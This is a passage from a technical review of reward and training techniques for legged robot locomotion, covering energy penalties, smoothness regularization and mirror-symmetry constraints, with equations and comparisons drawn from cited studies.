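These energy figures come from simulation. On the real robot, the policies produced the same footfall patterns without further training, at average speeds of 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 meters per second. The fast policy galloped for a few seconds before settling into its bouncing gait.

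When the team removed the energy term, every policy tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency. They judged that this could burn out real motors and would not transfer to the robot. Since they changed only the reward, the comparison is good evidence that an energy penalty can remove this fault. The penalty worked even in its signed form, perhaps because a tapping foot loses energy at every impact and the motors have to replace it.

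The energy term was not enough by itself. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. A single policy trained on randomly chosen speeds learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds where trotting wastes energy. To get all three gaits from one policy, the team first had it imitate the three separate policies, then phased out the imitation.

### Weights that adjust to the gait

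Power rises with speed, so a weight that suits a slow walk can be too heavy for a run. Liang and colleagues dealt with this by dividing power by the amount of motion:

$$R_{\text{en}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_j |\tau_j|\,|\dot q_j|}{1000\,|v_x| + 500\,|\omega_z|}\right)$$

where $\omega_z$ is the turning rate. In a straight line, the fraction is proportional to the energy used per meter. The exponential keeps the reward between 0 and 1, the same range as the reward for tracking forward speed. One policy for the Unitree Go1, another robot dog, then changed gait as its commanded speed rose. It placed its feet one at a time up to about 0.4 meters per second, walked on diagonal pairs up to 1.1, trotted up to 1.7, and above that trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground.

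The result still depended on the weight $\alpha$ of the energy term. At $\alpha = 0$, the robot bounced on all four feet at every speed. At 1, it changed gait as described. At 1.5, it stopped moving whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 meters per second.

The formula helps explain why $\alpha = 1$ is safe. A robot that tracks its commanded speed perfectly earns 1 from the speed term, while a motionless robot commanded to run earns almost nothing from it and at most $\alpha$ from the energy term. If the other terms are equal, standing still cannot outscore perfect tracking at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 1.5$ it can, if running uses enough energy. Inactivity could then be the best-scoring policy, which it was not for Yu and colleagues' biped. The energy term did not control the Go1's behavior by itself, so it needed extra penalties on collisions, joint limits and rapid joint commands. The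 team suspected that the robot was too light for its powerful motors.

Another approach replaces the weight with a budget. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a 70-centimeter humanoid, to maximize its task reward while keeping the energy cost $C$ below a limit $b$. The method subtracts $\lambda(C - b)$ from the objective and updates the multiplier $\lambda$ as training proceeds:

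$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(C - b)\}$$

with $\beta$ a small step size. The multiplier acts as an energy weight that rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. Because $\lambda$ starts at zero, the robot can learn to stay up before energy counts for much. This may be a large part of the method's advantage, since it avoids the same early trap as the virtual assistant.

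In simulation, the team tried nine fixed weights for the energy penalty, and none balanced energy use with stability. Low weights saved little energy, and high weights led to frequent falls. The energy budget also had to be tuned, but in joules. Ordinary training used about 100 joules per 24-second episode at 0.1 meters per second, so the team tried limits from 20 to 100 joules and settled on 60, or 2.5 watts. On the real robot, at about 0.12 meters per second, the motors averaged 1.75 watts with the budget policy, 3.91 with the fixed-penalty policy, and 9.12 with a conventional controller. Power varied widely, with a standard deviation of about half the mean for each method, and the team had selected runs with similar speeds.

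The robot BRUCE walked with straighter knees, lighter steps and less shaking than under the other controllers. But the training constrained both energy and left-right differences in the actions, and the robot walked unnaturally when Huang and colleagues dropped the symmetry constraint.

### Training on a virtual slope

Some simple two-legged machines can walk down a shallow slope powered only by gravity, which is called passive dynamic walking. Choi and colleagues used this idea to influence which gait a Unitree G1 humanoid finds early in training. They kept the floor flat but tilted gravity by 5 degrees, which pushes the 33-kilogram robot forward with about 29 newtons. The tilt later faded to zero, and the final 44 percent of training used normal gravity.

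Two extra reward terms, the penalty on positive power and a reward for any forward speed within a broad band, faded along with the tilt. The speed reward was essential. Without it, the robot either moved on one leg, with large speed errors, or used much more energy to walk. A small penalty on absolute power stayed in place throughout training, for the baseline as well.

Over five training runs in simulation, the full method cut the cost of transport by 6.8, 9.7, 13.2 and 15.2 percent at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 meters per second, respectively, with no measurable loss of speed tracking. At 1 meter per second, the two reward terms without the tilt reduced it by 5.9 percent, and the tilt with only the speed band reduced it by 2.1 percent. The tilt did not make the robot start stepping any sooner, so it seems to help by steering the search toward a more efficient gait. In a separate test, keeping the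 tilt on throughout training roughly doubled the cost of transport at 2 meters per second.

The hardware evidence is weaker. The new policy's energy cost for walking forward was 16.3 percent lower than its baseline's when both used a motion prior. When neither did, it was 4.5 percent lower, which was within the variation between trials. The energy cost for walking backward barely differed from the baseline's in either case. The team tested one policy per condition, with two to six walks in each direction.

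### Are natural gaits the cheapest?

The best support for this claim is that gaits change with speed. The A1 and the Go1 both walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones, though neither robot's reward specified a gait. In studies of horses, too, each gait is economical only over a certain range of speeds. Yu and colleagues' biped walked at 1 meter per second and ran at 5 with nearly the same reward. However, speed does not always determine the gait, since their simulated quadruped either trotted or galloped at high speed, depending on the random seed.

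These results mostly concern the order in which the feet land, and a robot can move oddly in many ways without changing that order. They also show only that training reached a gait that uses fairly little energy, not that it uses the least possible. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* compared walking, trotting and bouncing across speeds, but no stranger gaits. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues' simulated robots used one such gait, the rapid shuffle on nearly straight legs. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their energy measure cannot distinguish long strides from quick, short ones at the same speed.

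Penalizing energy use also encourages a robot to do no more than the training task requires. Huang and colleagues note that a robot can save energy on flat ground by barely lifting its feet, but that this will not get it up stairs. They suggest relaxing the energy limit when stairs are ahead. The small bumps in the A1's training ground served a similar purpose by making the robot lift its feet higher without a separate reward for doing so.

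The most efficient gait also depends on the body, and the G1 lacks a human's springy tendons. In human walking, the ankles and hips each supply 40 to 50 percent of the positive joint power and the knees only 14 to 17 percent, according to measurements that Choi and colleagues cite. Without a motion prior, the G1's ankles supplied about 5 percent of the positive work in the main leg joints and its knees about a third. The virtual-slope training made the robot's walk more efficient but moved both shares slightly further from the human pattern, with the ankle share falling from 5.4 to 5.1 percent and the knee share rising from 30.9 to 34.0 percent.

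## Smoothness penalties

An energy penalty discourages vibration only because vibration takes work, and for a light robot with strong motors the work may be small. Smoothness penalties penalize the rapid switching directly. They can remove most of it for a modest loss of task reward, but they also tend to slow a robot's reactions, and they do not affect many other faults.

### Why policies switch so fast

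Learned policies switch rapidly even on trivial tasks. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout et al., 2020) describes a one-dimensional problem in which the policy observes its distance from a goal and its action moves it directly. The ideal action equals the distance, and there is no noise. The trained policies instead pushed at close to full strength in one direction or the other, a pattern called bang-bang control, so they oscillated around the goal. The researchers suspected that policies acquire this behavior early in training and then fail to unlearn it.

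Such a policy is a very steep function, because a tiny change in the state can reverse the action. *LipsNet*, which proposes a smoother network design, attributes fluctuating actions to this steepness. If a policy's target angle changes by 50 radians for each radian of measured joint angle, sensor noise of 0.01 radians shifts the target by 0.5 radians. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) points to another cause, errors in the estimate of future reward used in training, which can push the policy toward extreme outputs.

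This usually causes no trouble in simulation because simulated motors are nearly ideal. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that a simulated motor can produce the requested torque in any state. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) adds that its torque can also change infinitely fast. Real motors are limited in both respects. Mysore and colleagues' drone had previously flown with a learned controller that tracked commands well in simulation, but policies trained the same way often overheated the real motors or made the drone unflyable.

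### Penalties in the reward

The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for changing the action. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, tested one with two parts:

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = -w_1\|a_t - a_{t-1}\| - w_2\|a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\|$$

The first-order part penalizes any change between consecutive actions. The second-order part is zero while the action changes at a steady rate, and large when that change starts, stops or reverses. A penalty on joint acceleration, $-w\|\ddot\theta\|^2$, applies to the body's motion instead of the commands.

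Squaring matters here too, because it makes the penalty depend on how fast the target moves. Suppose a joint's target moves 0.6 radians without reversing. The first-order penalty above totals 0.6 whether the move takes 5 steps or 25, so it discourages reversals but not speed. A squared penalty totals $0.6^2/n$ over $n$ equal steps, which is 0.072 for 5 steps and 0.014 for 25, so it penalizes the faster move five times as heavily.

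In Chen and colleagues' simulations, standard smoothness rewards cut the jitter in a humanoid's actions by 86 percent and its task return by 8 percent. Panchal and colleagues compared two penalties on a simulated Unitree G1, one with only a first-order term and one with both first- and second-order terms. With the second penalty, the average action rate in the lower body was 5.92 radians per second instead of 11.99, and the return for tracking speed was 36.02 instead of 39.02. The two penalties came from different earlier systems, so their weights may also have contributed to the difference.

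As with energy penalties, the weight can easily be too high or too low, as Christmann, Luo and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024). Random exploration adds to the difficulty because policies explore by adding noise to their actions during training, and a penalty on the sampled actions also penalizes that noise.

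### Penalties in the loss

Mysore and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the training loss. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximizes

$$J(\theta) - \lambda_T\,\|\pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi_\theta(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi_\theta(\bar s_t)\|$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the action the policy chooses in state $s$, without exploration noise. The temporal term keeps the actions for successive states close together. The spatial term keeps the action for $s_t$ close to the action for a nearby state $\bar s_t$, generated by adding random noise to $s_t$. Training can compute the gradients of these terms directly, whereas it has to estimate the gradient of a reward penalty from sampled experience.

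CAPS made actions smoother on average in all 16 combinations of four learning algorithms and four simulated tasks, with 11 policies trained for each combination. The smoothness score weights each frequency by its amplitude, and lower scores mean smoother actions. With one algorithm, a four-legged walker's score fell from 6.09 to 1.60 while its average reward rose from 3,735 to 4,257. On a pendulum-balancing task, three of the four algorithms earned less reward because the smoother policies took longer to reach the goal.

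The hardware test used a quadrotor drone that had to follow commanded rotation rates:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier learned controller | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Conventional controller | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 |

CAPS drew almost 80 percent less current than the earlier learned controller, but its tracking error was almost 80 percent higher, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flight. The earlier controller also had a much more elaborate reward, so these differences can't be attributed to the loss terms alone. The comparison favors CAPS on reliability, since all ten CAPS policies were fit to fly, while the earlier controller was the best of a batch that mostly transferred poorly.

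Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, argued that CAPS can smooth too much. Its temporal term links every action to the next, so in the extreme case the policy gives the same action in every state. His alternative, a locally Lipschitz continuous constraint (L2C2), draws a state $\tilde s$ from a region around $s_t$ whose size depends on how far the body moves in one step. It then penalizes the difference in the policy's output relative to the distance between the two states:

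$$\lambda_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_\pi\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t),\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big)}{d_s(s_t,\tilde s)}\right]$$

where $d_\pi$ measures the difference between two action distributions and $d_s$ the distance between two states. Very close states, which mostly differ by noise, get a strong penalty, while states a full step apart get a weaker one. A similar term smooths the estimate of future reward.

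Kobayashi tested L2C2 only in simulation, on four tasks with noisy observations, using 18 random seeds. For a four-legged walker, L2C2 reduced the average change in action from 0.635 to 0.531, while the reward stayed about the same (2,724 without smoothing and 2,763 with it). Some runs learned late or failed. A one-legged hopper earned 34 percent more reward, but its actions became slightly less smooth.

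CAPS almost froze the walker in the same test, with an average change in action of 0.002 and a reward of 911. Kobayashi used the settings from the published code without tuning them. Christmann and colleagues later used the same three values on their robot dog, where CAPS barely changed the smoothness of the actions. The effect of a weight evidently depends on the task and the rest of the training setup, so published weights are a poor guide for a new robot.

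### Limiting the policy's slope

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. A small $K$ means a gentle slope everywhere. Enforcing this for every state is impractical, so Chen and colleagues penalized the average squared slope over the states and actions that the policy encounters:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda_{\text{gp}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a|s)\|^2\right]$$

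The gradient $\nabla_s$ describes how the log-probability of an action changes with the state. For a single action drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected penalty in state $s$ is $\|\nabla_s \mu\|^2/\sigma^2$. If training can also adjust $\sigma$, a policy could lower its penalty by acting more randomly. Because the penalty is averaged over the states the policy visits, its actions can still change sharply in states it rarely visits. Adversarial motion priors use a similar penalty on the discriminator, but to stabilize its training.

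Chen and colleagues compared the gradient penalty to the usual alternatives, with three training runs per method. They measured jitter using the third derivative of the actions.

| Method, in simulation | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Gradient penalty | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |

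The gradient penalty gave the smoothest actions, and the difference between its return and that of smoothness rewards was within the variation between runs. It has only one weight to tune, which is $\lambda_{\text{gp}} = 0.002$ in the table. Raising the weight to 0.01 lowered the return to 16.11 and reduced the average joint speed by about three quarters, which the team described as sluggish behavior. The penalty also has to cover everything the policy observes. When it covered only the current observation and not past ones, jitter more than doubled to 7.16.

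With the same weight, policies walked on four types of real humanoid robot, on smooth, soft and rough ground. Average action jitter stayed between 1.1 and 1.7 on the three types with published measurements. These results show that the method transfers to real robots. They don't show that it transfers better than smoothness rewards, because the team did not run any other smoothing method on the hardware. The robots only walked, and Chen and colleagues wanted tests on running and jumping.

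### Filtering the actions

A low-pass filter smooths the commands after the policy has produced them. A simple version blends each new action with the previous output:

$$y_t = \alpha\,y_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,a_t$$

On a robot that receives 50 commands a second, the filter with $\alpha = 0.8$ shrinks a command that reverses at every step to 11 percent of its size. But it also delays slow movements by $\alpha/(1-\alpha) = 4$ steps, or 80 milliseconds. If the policy suddenly outputs a new leg position, the first filtered command covers 20 percent of the distance, and the commands take another 0.2 seconds to reach 90 percent.

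Adding a filter to a finished policy can be risky, because the policy learned to control a body without the filter's delay. In Mysore and colleagues' one-dimensional problem, two filters caused small overshoots and oscillations, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place creates another problem, because the filter's output depends on past actions and the body's current state is no longer enough to predict what will happen next. Giving the policy a history of actions and observations can fix this, but the team could not get it to work on the drone.

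Christmann and colleagues note that filters are nonetheless common and effective in robotics. They add that a filter can make the policy's raw output oscillate more, because it smooths only the commands that reach the motors.

### Comparisons between methods

Christmann and colleagues compared CAPS, L2C2, three network designs and two combinations on eight tasks, with nine training runs each. They did not test filters, the gradient penalty or reward penalties on actions. A combination of L2C2 and LipsNet, whose layers learn a limit on their steepness in each state, did best overall. For a simulated robot dog following speed commands, it improved the smoothness score from 0.40 to 0.26 (lower is better) but reduced the return from 5.98 to 5.83.

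The differences were smaller on the real robot dog. All the smoothed policies had trained with random variation in friction, mass and sensor noise, and this variation alone made an ordinary policy much smoother. In two of the three hardware tasks, several smoothing methods did worse than this ordinary policy. L2C2 and its combination with LipsNet still gave clear improvements. *DAMPER* (2026) compares a newer set of five methods, including CAPS and L2C2, on six simulated tasks, but again without reward penalties or filters.

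Panchal and colleagues' comparison for humanoids is broader and less favorable to the gradient penalty. On the simulated G1, the penalty gave a lower-body action rate of 8.75, compared with 5.92 for smoothness rewards, and a lower return of 30.73, compared with 36.02. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results, but the robots and training setups differed, and a penalty this sensitive to its weight may need tuning for each robot. The penalty is still used, and *DAMP* (2026) combines it with an adversarial motion prior for humanoid walking.

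Panchal and colleagues' own method, DeCap, sets physical limits instead of weights. As a joint's speed, acceleration, torque or action rate approaches its limit, the training episode becomes more likely to end, which forfeits future reward. The limits are much stricter for the arms than for the legs. For example, the acceleration limit is 20 radians per second squared for the arms and 600 for the legs. On the real G1, the arms' action rate was 0.25 with smoothness rewards and 0.10 with DeCap, while the lower body's barely changed, from 1.04 to 1.03. In simulation, DeCap's return was slightly lower, at 35.00. The team did not test the gradient penalty on the real robot.

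### Smooth limps and quick steps

A hypothetical biped illustrates which gaits a smoothness penalty favors. It receives 50 target angles a second for each hip, and the penalty is the squared change from each target to the next, with a weight of 1.

| Movement | Penalty per second |
|---|---|
| Even walk, both hips swinging 0.4 radians each way once a second | 0.13 |
| Limp, one hip swinging 0.4 radians each way and the other 0.1 | 0.07 |
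| Vibration, both hips alternating by 0.05 radians each way at every step | 1.00 |
| Recovery step, one hip moving 0.6 radians in 0.1 seconds | 0.72 while it lasts |

The penalty discourages the vibration but favors the limp over the even walk, because the stiff leg moves less. A second-order or acceleration penalty would also favor the limp, and a policy can limp with gradual movements. The recovery step accumulates penalty more than five times as fast as ordinary walking, although the robot may need that step after a push.

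A fall usually loses far more reward than one quick step, so a moderate penalty need not prevent recovery. Panchal and colleagues' simulated humanoid returned to its commanded speed after pushes every four seconds. But when they made DeCap's penalty rise more sharply near the limits, the humanoid's average speed error grew from 0.30 to 0.38 meters per second. The trade-off is harder with uniform penalties, which limit the policy's sensitivity equally in all directions, because they dampen its response to real pushes as well as to sensor noise. Earlier humanoid work typically used such uniform limits, according to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026).

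In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-kilogram humanoid to copy a large set of human movements. It kept failing at some fast but feasible ones, such as rapid changes of direction, even when they trained only on the failures. They concluded that penalties on effort and action changes were suppressing the forceful actions these movements required. For a policy specializing in such movements, they removed both kinds of penalty from the reward, kept the penalties for exceeding physical limits, and encouraged smoothness through the training loss instead. One loss term they tested was a variant of CAPS from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It penalizes changes in the rate at which actions change, so a large, steady movement incurs little penalty. The final controller, which also drew on a second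 specialist trained under altered gravity, succeeded at more of the difficult movements than the baseline.

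## Mirror-symmetry constraints

Mirror-symmetry constraints target limping, which smoothness penalties can favor, by requiring the policy to treat the left and right sides of the body alike. They do not prevent faults that both sides share, such as vibrating both feet in unison.

A robot with a symmetric body can still learn an asymmetric policy. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain*, trained a controller for the A1 robot dog and found it less stable on its left side. The robot fell after slipping to the left at high speed. A policy trained from a different random seed kept its balance under a steady pull to the left but fell under a pull to the right. Chang and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced training data. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*,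 write that once an asymmetry appears, further training tends to magnify it.

### Reflecting states and actions

The constraint needs two functions. $M_s$ turns a state into its left-right mirror image, and $M_a$ does the same for an action. Both swap the values of the left and right joints, and reverse the sign for joints whose direction of rotation flips in a mirror. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT*, list the rules for a Unitree G1 humanoid, which include the following (with $x$ pointing forward, $y$ sideways and $z$ up):

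| Quantity | Original | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the base | $(v_x, v_y, v_z)$ | $(v_x, -v_y, v_z)$ |
| Rotation rate of the base | $(\omega_x, \omega_y, \omega_z)$ | $(-\omega_x, \omega_y, -\omega_z)$ |
| Commanded velocity and turning rate | $(\hat v_x, \hat v_y, \hat\omega_z)$ | $(\hat v_x, -\hat v_y, -\hat\omega_z)$ |
| Gait phase of the left and right legs | $(\phi_l, \phi_r)$ | $(\phi_r, \phi_l)$ |

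Rolling and turning reverse in a mirror but pitching forward does not, so the rotation rates follow a different pattern from the velocities. A robot with a camera also needs a mirroring rule for images. *SSR* (2026) defines this rule on a network's compressed output rather than on the images themselves, by swapping the output's left and right groups of channels.

A policy is symmetric if, for every state $s$,

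$$\pi(M_s(s)) = M_a(\pi(s))$$

If a biped with its left foot forward sets its left hip to 0.2 radians and its right hip to 0.4, a mirror-symmetry constraint requires it to set its right hip to 0.2 and its left hip to 0.4 in the mirrored pose, with its right foot forward. For a policy that samples its actions, the mirrored action must be as likely in the mirrored state as the original action is in the original state.

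The condition makes sense when the body, the ground and the task are all symmetric. Every trajectory then has a mirrored counterpart that earns the same rewards, as Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain*.

### The mirror loss

Yu and colleagues turned the condition into a penalty on the squared mismatch between the two sides:

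$$L_{\text{sym}}(\theta) = \sum_i \left\| \pi_\theta(s_i) - M_a\big(\pi_\theta(M_s(s_i))\big) \right\|^2$$

Training minimizes the sum of the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and the mirror-symmetry loss, which has a weight of 4. The robot doesn't have to visit the mirrored state, because the policy network can compute an action for any state.

The mismatch could have been a reward term, since it is available at every step. Yu and colleagues rejected this because the mismatch depends directly on the policy's parameters $\theta$. Policy-gradient methods assume that changing $\theta$ changes the probability of a trajectory but not the return of a given trajectory. If the return $R_\theta$ does depend on $\theta$, the correct gradient has an extra term:

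$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta\right]$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$. The usual estimate contains only the first term, which would encourage the policy to steer toward states where the mismatch happens to be small. The missing term is the one that directly reduces the mismatch in a given state. As part of the loss, the mismatch contributes that gradient exactly.

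The torque-based symmetry index of the resulting gaits was much lower with the mirror loss. All the policies in this table also trained with temporary physical assistance:

| Task | Symmetry index with mirror loss | Symmetry index without |
|---|---|---|
| Biped walking | 0.0153 | 0.1126 |
| Biped running | 0.0026 | 0.4982 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.0082 | 0.0685 |
| Humanoid running | 0.0144 | 0.0391 |

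The largest improvement was in the running biped, which had been using one leg much harder than the other. The mirror loss also reduced the humanoid's average torque by 21 percent in walking and 8 percent in running.

A low index did not always mean a better gait. The jerky, high-torque biped from ordinary training had a lower index (0.0416) than the biped trained with assistance alone, because its legs were overworking by similar amounts.

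The mirror loss also roughly doubled the speed of learning in these tasks, but only when combined with the assistance. *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues, 2019) points out that, in Yu and colleagues' learning curves, the mirror loss without assistance brought no significant improvement and made one humanoid task worse.

### Mirrored copies of experience

A simpler method adds mirrored data and leaves the loss unchanged. For every recorded step with state $s$, action $a$ and reward $r$, it adds a copy with state $M_s(s)$, action $M_a(a)$ and the same reward. If swinging the left leg forward worked well in some state, the policy also learns to swing the right leg forward in the mirrored state.

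The copies cause a problem for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient algorithm behind most of these experiments. PPO expects its data to come from the policy it is improving. It gathers a batch with the current policy $\pi_k$, makes several small updates, and weights each sample by how much more or less probable the action has become:

$$\eta = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}$$

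PPO discourages updates that move this ratio far from 1. But the mirrored action was not sampled from $\pi_k$ in the mirrored state, and an asymmetric $\pi_k$ might assign it almost no probability there. The denominator for a mirrored sample can then be tiny, so small updates can change the ratio enormously.

Mittal and colleagues corrected the denominator. They imagined a mirrored version of $\pi_k$ gathering the mirrored data. Its probability of choosing $M_a(a)$ in $M_s(s)$ is exactly $\pi_k(a|s)$, so the ratio for a mirrored sample should be

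$$\eta' = \frac{\pi_\theta(M_a(a)\,|\,M_s(s))}{\pi_k(a|s)}$$

An invented one-joint example shows the difference. A policy samples hip targets from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians. In one state, the mean target for the left hip is 0.5 radians, and the policy samples exactly that value. In the mirrored state, the mean target for the right hip should also be 0.5 but is −0.1. The mirrored action is three standard deviations from that mean, where the probability density is about 1 percent of its peak.

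With the uncorrected denominator, the ratio starts at 1, so this very improbable sample counts in full. Moving the average only 0.05 radians toward the mirrored action doubles the ratio. With the corrected denominator, the ratio starts at about 0.01, and the sample has little influence until the policy becomes more symmetric.

In Mittal and colleagues' tests on balancing a pole on a cart, the uncorrected method made training unstable, while the corrected one converged in all five runs. The correction assumes that the policy visits states and their mirror images about equally often. This assumption roughly holds if training starts from a network with small weights, whose actions are all close to zero. With larger starting weights, the policies were less symmetric and received less reward. Adding a small mirror loss restored much of the symmetry but not the performance.

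Off-policy algorithms learn from stored experience that need not come from the current policy. Mishra and colleagues added mirrored copies of this experience to one such algorithm, and a simulated quadruped earned higher rewards for walking and running across ten random seeds. They had slowed data collection to imitate a real robot, which makes extra data more valuable, and they called the result preliminary.

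### Symmetric networks and mirroring by phase

A designer can also build a network that satisfies the condition whatever its weights are. Abdolhosseini and colleagues used one network $f$ for both sides of the body and gave it the state and its mirror image in opposite orders:

$$\pi_{\text{side}}(s) = \begin{bmatrix} f(s,\, M_s(s)) \\ f(M_s(s),\, s) \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row controls one side and the bottom row the other. Reflecting the state swaps the two inputs and therefore the rows, as the condition requires. Joints in the middle of the body have no partner. If mirroring leaves such a joint's command unchanged, as when the torso bends forward, the output can be $h(s) + h(M_s(s))$. If mirroring reverses the command, as when the torso bends sideways, the output can be $h(s) - h(M_s(s))$.

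Input normalization can easily break the guarantee by accident. Training usually normalizes each input using its running mean and standard deviation, and if these differ between, say, the left and right knees, the normalized inputs no longer mirror each other. Computing the statistics from both the original and mirrored data avoids this.

PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and this estimate should be the same for a state and its mirror image. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) tests a humanoid controller whose policy and critic are both symmetric. Replacing the symmetric critic with an ordinary one raised the velocity error by 12.2 percent and a measure of asymmetry over time by 17.0 percent. Abdolhosseini and colleagues had also found that a simulated walker learned better with a symmetric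 critic.

Chang and colleagues added symmetry after training. They struck the simulated robot to find out which side the policy handled better, made a mirrored version of the network, and added a selector that switches between the two. The robot could then use its stronger responses on both sides.

Mirroring by gait phase applies to robots that walk to a clock. Let the phase $\phi$ run from 0 to 1 over each stride. The policy learns only the first half of the stride, and the second half uses its reflection:

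$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & 0 \le \phi < 0.5 \\ M_a(\pi(M_s(s_t))) & 0.5 \le \phi < 1 \end{cases}$$

This requires no change to the learning algorithm, but it fixes the length of the stride in advance, and the commands can jump when the halves switch.

### Comparisons of symmetry and return

Abdolhosseini and colleagues compared all four methods on four simulated tasks, training each method five times per task. In the first two tasks, walkers had to travel over flat ground, one confined to a plane and the other free to move in three dimensions. The third task required precise steps on separate blocks, and in the fourth, the two-legged robot Cassie imitated a reference motion.

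They considered the torque-based symmetry index misleading, partly because a strong right hip can cancel out a strong left knee. They therefore added a measure based on movement. It traces each joint's angle and velocity through a stride, shifts one side in time until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining difference. Lower is better:

| Method | Walker in a plane | Walker in 3D | Stepping blocks | Cassie |
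|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.06 | 2.16 | no steady gait | 0.49 |
| Mirrored copies | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mirror loss | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Mirroring by phase | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Symmetric network | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Every method improved on the baseline, but none was best throughout. The torque index did not always follow this pattern. With the mirror loss, Cassie's torque index rose from 0.093 to 0.157, even though its movements became more symmetric. The symmetric network had the worst torque index on the stepping blocks, at 0.29, although it is the only method that guarantees a symmetric policy.

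The constraints had no consistent effect on the speed of learning. In the 3D walking task, the unconstrained policy eventually earned a higher return than all the symmetric ones. On the stepping blocks it also earned fairly high rewards, but made no real progress in any of its five runs and often paused near the start without taking a step.

Mittal and colleagues judged mirrored copies more favorably. They were more concerned with equal ability at mirrored tasks, such as climbing a box in front of the robot or behind it, than with even strides. With the corrected PPO ratio, mirrored copies raised the average return of ANYmal, a four-legged research robot, by about 12 percent in both climbing a box (from 15.54 to 17.46) and pushing a cube (from 16.33 to 18.37). The largest difference in return between equivalent goals fell from 1.02 to 0.12 in climbing and from 2.26 to 0.42 in pushing. An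 ordinary policy usually learned to climb in only one direction, so the robot turned around before a climb and again on top of the box.

In the same experiments, the mirror loss made policies more symmetric but reduced their return and slowed learning, more so at higher weights. Mittal and colleagues suggest that this happens because the loss pulls the actions in two mirrored states toward each other regardless of which earned more. Training on mirrored copies reinforces the more rewarding action on both sides. Abdolhosseini and colleagues had found in 2019 that the weight of the mirror loss was unimportant for walking, so the difference in results could also come from the tasks.

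Recent results for humanoids mostly favor symmetry. In the 2025 comparison, a symmetry loss lowered an ordinary policy's velocity error of 16.43 by 15.3 percent, and the fully symmetric network beat the baselines on both tracking and symmetry. *PhoneBot* (2026) compares training runs with and without mirroring on a cheap humanoid controlled by a smartphone. The runs with mirroring learned faster and reached a higher return. Without mirroring, the policies from some random seeds lifted the swinging foot, while others kept it low and dragged it. Here symmetry seems to have helped training escape a degenerate gait that can still earn a forward-speed reward.

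### Hopping and the choice of a first foot

A symmetric policy can still produce an uneven gait. The condition links its action in one state to its action in the mirrored state, which the body may never visit. A policy could limp on whichever leg starts in front. Abdolhosseini and colleagues warn of a related gait in which one foot always stays in front, perhaps because this helps with balance.

A symmetric gait can also be the wrong one. Mishra and colleagues note that a symmetric policy can move the legs alternately, as in human walking, or both together. The movement measure in the table above would not distinguish these two gaits, because it shifts the two sides in time before comparing them. Yu and colleagues' humanoid hopped when they greatly increased its leg strength.

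Hopping is especially likely from a perfectly symmetric pose, where the state is its own mirror image. If $s = M_s(s)$, then

$$\pi(s) = \pi(M_s(s)) = M_a(\pi(s))$$

so the action is its own mirror image too. Both legs receive matching commands, and if the physics is symmetric and nothing is random, the next state is also perfectly symmetric. The same argument applies at every later step. The robot can stand, crouch or hop, but it has no way to choose a first foot. Poses close to perfect symmetry also cause difficulty, because a smooth policy gives nearly matching commands there.

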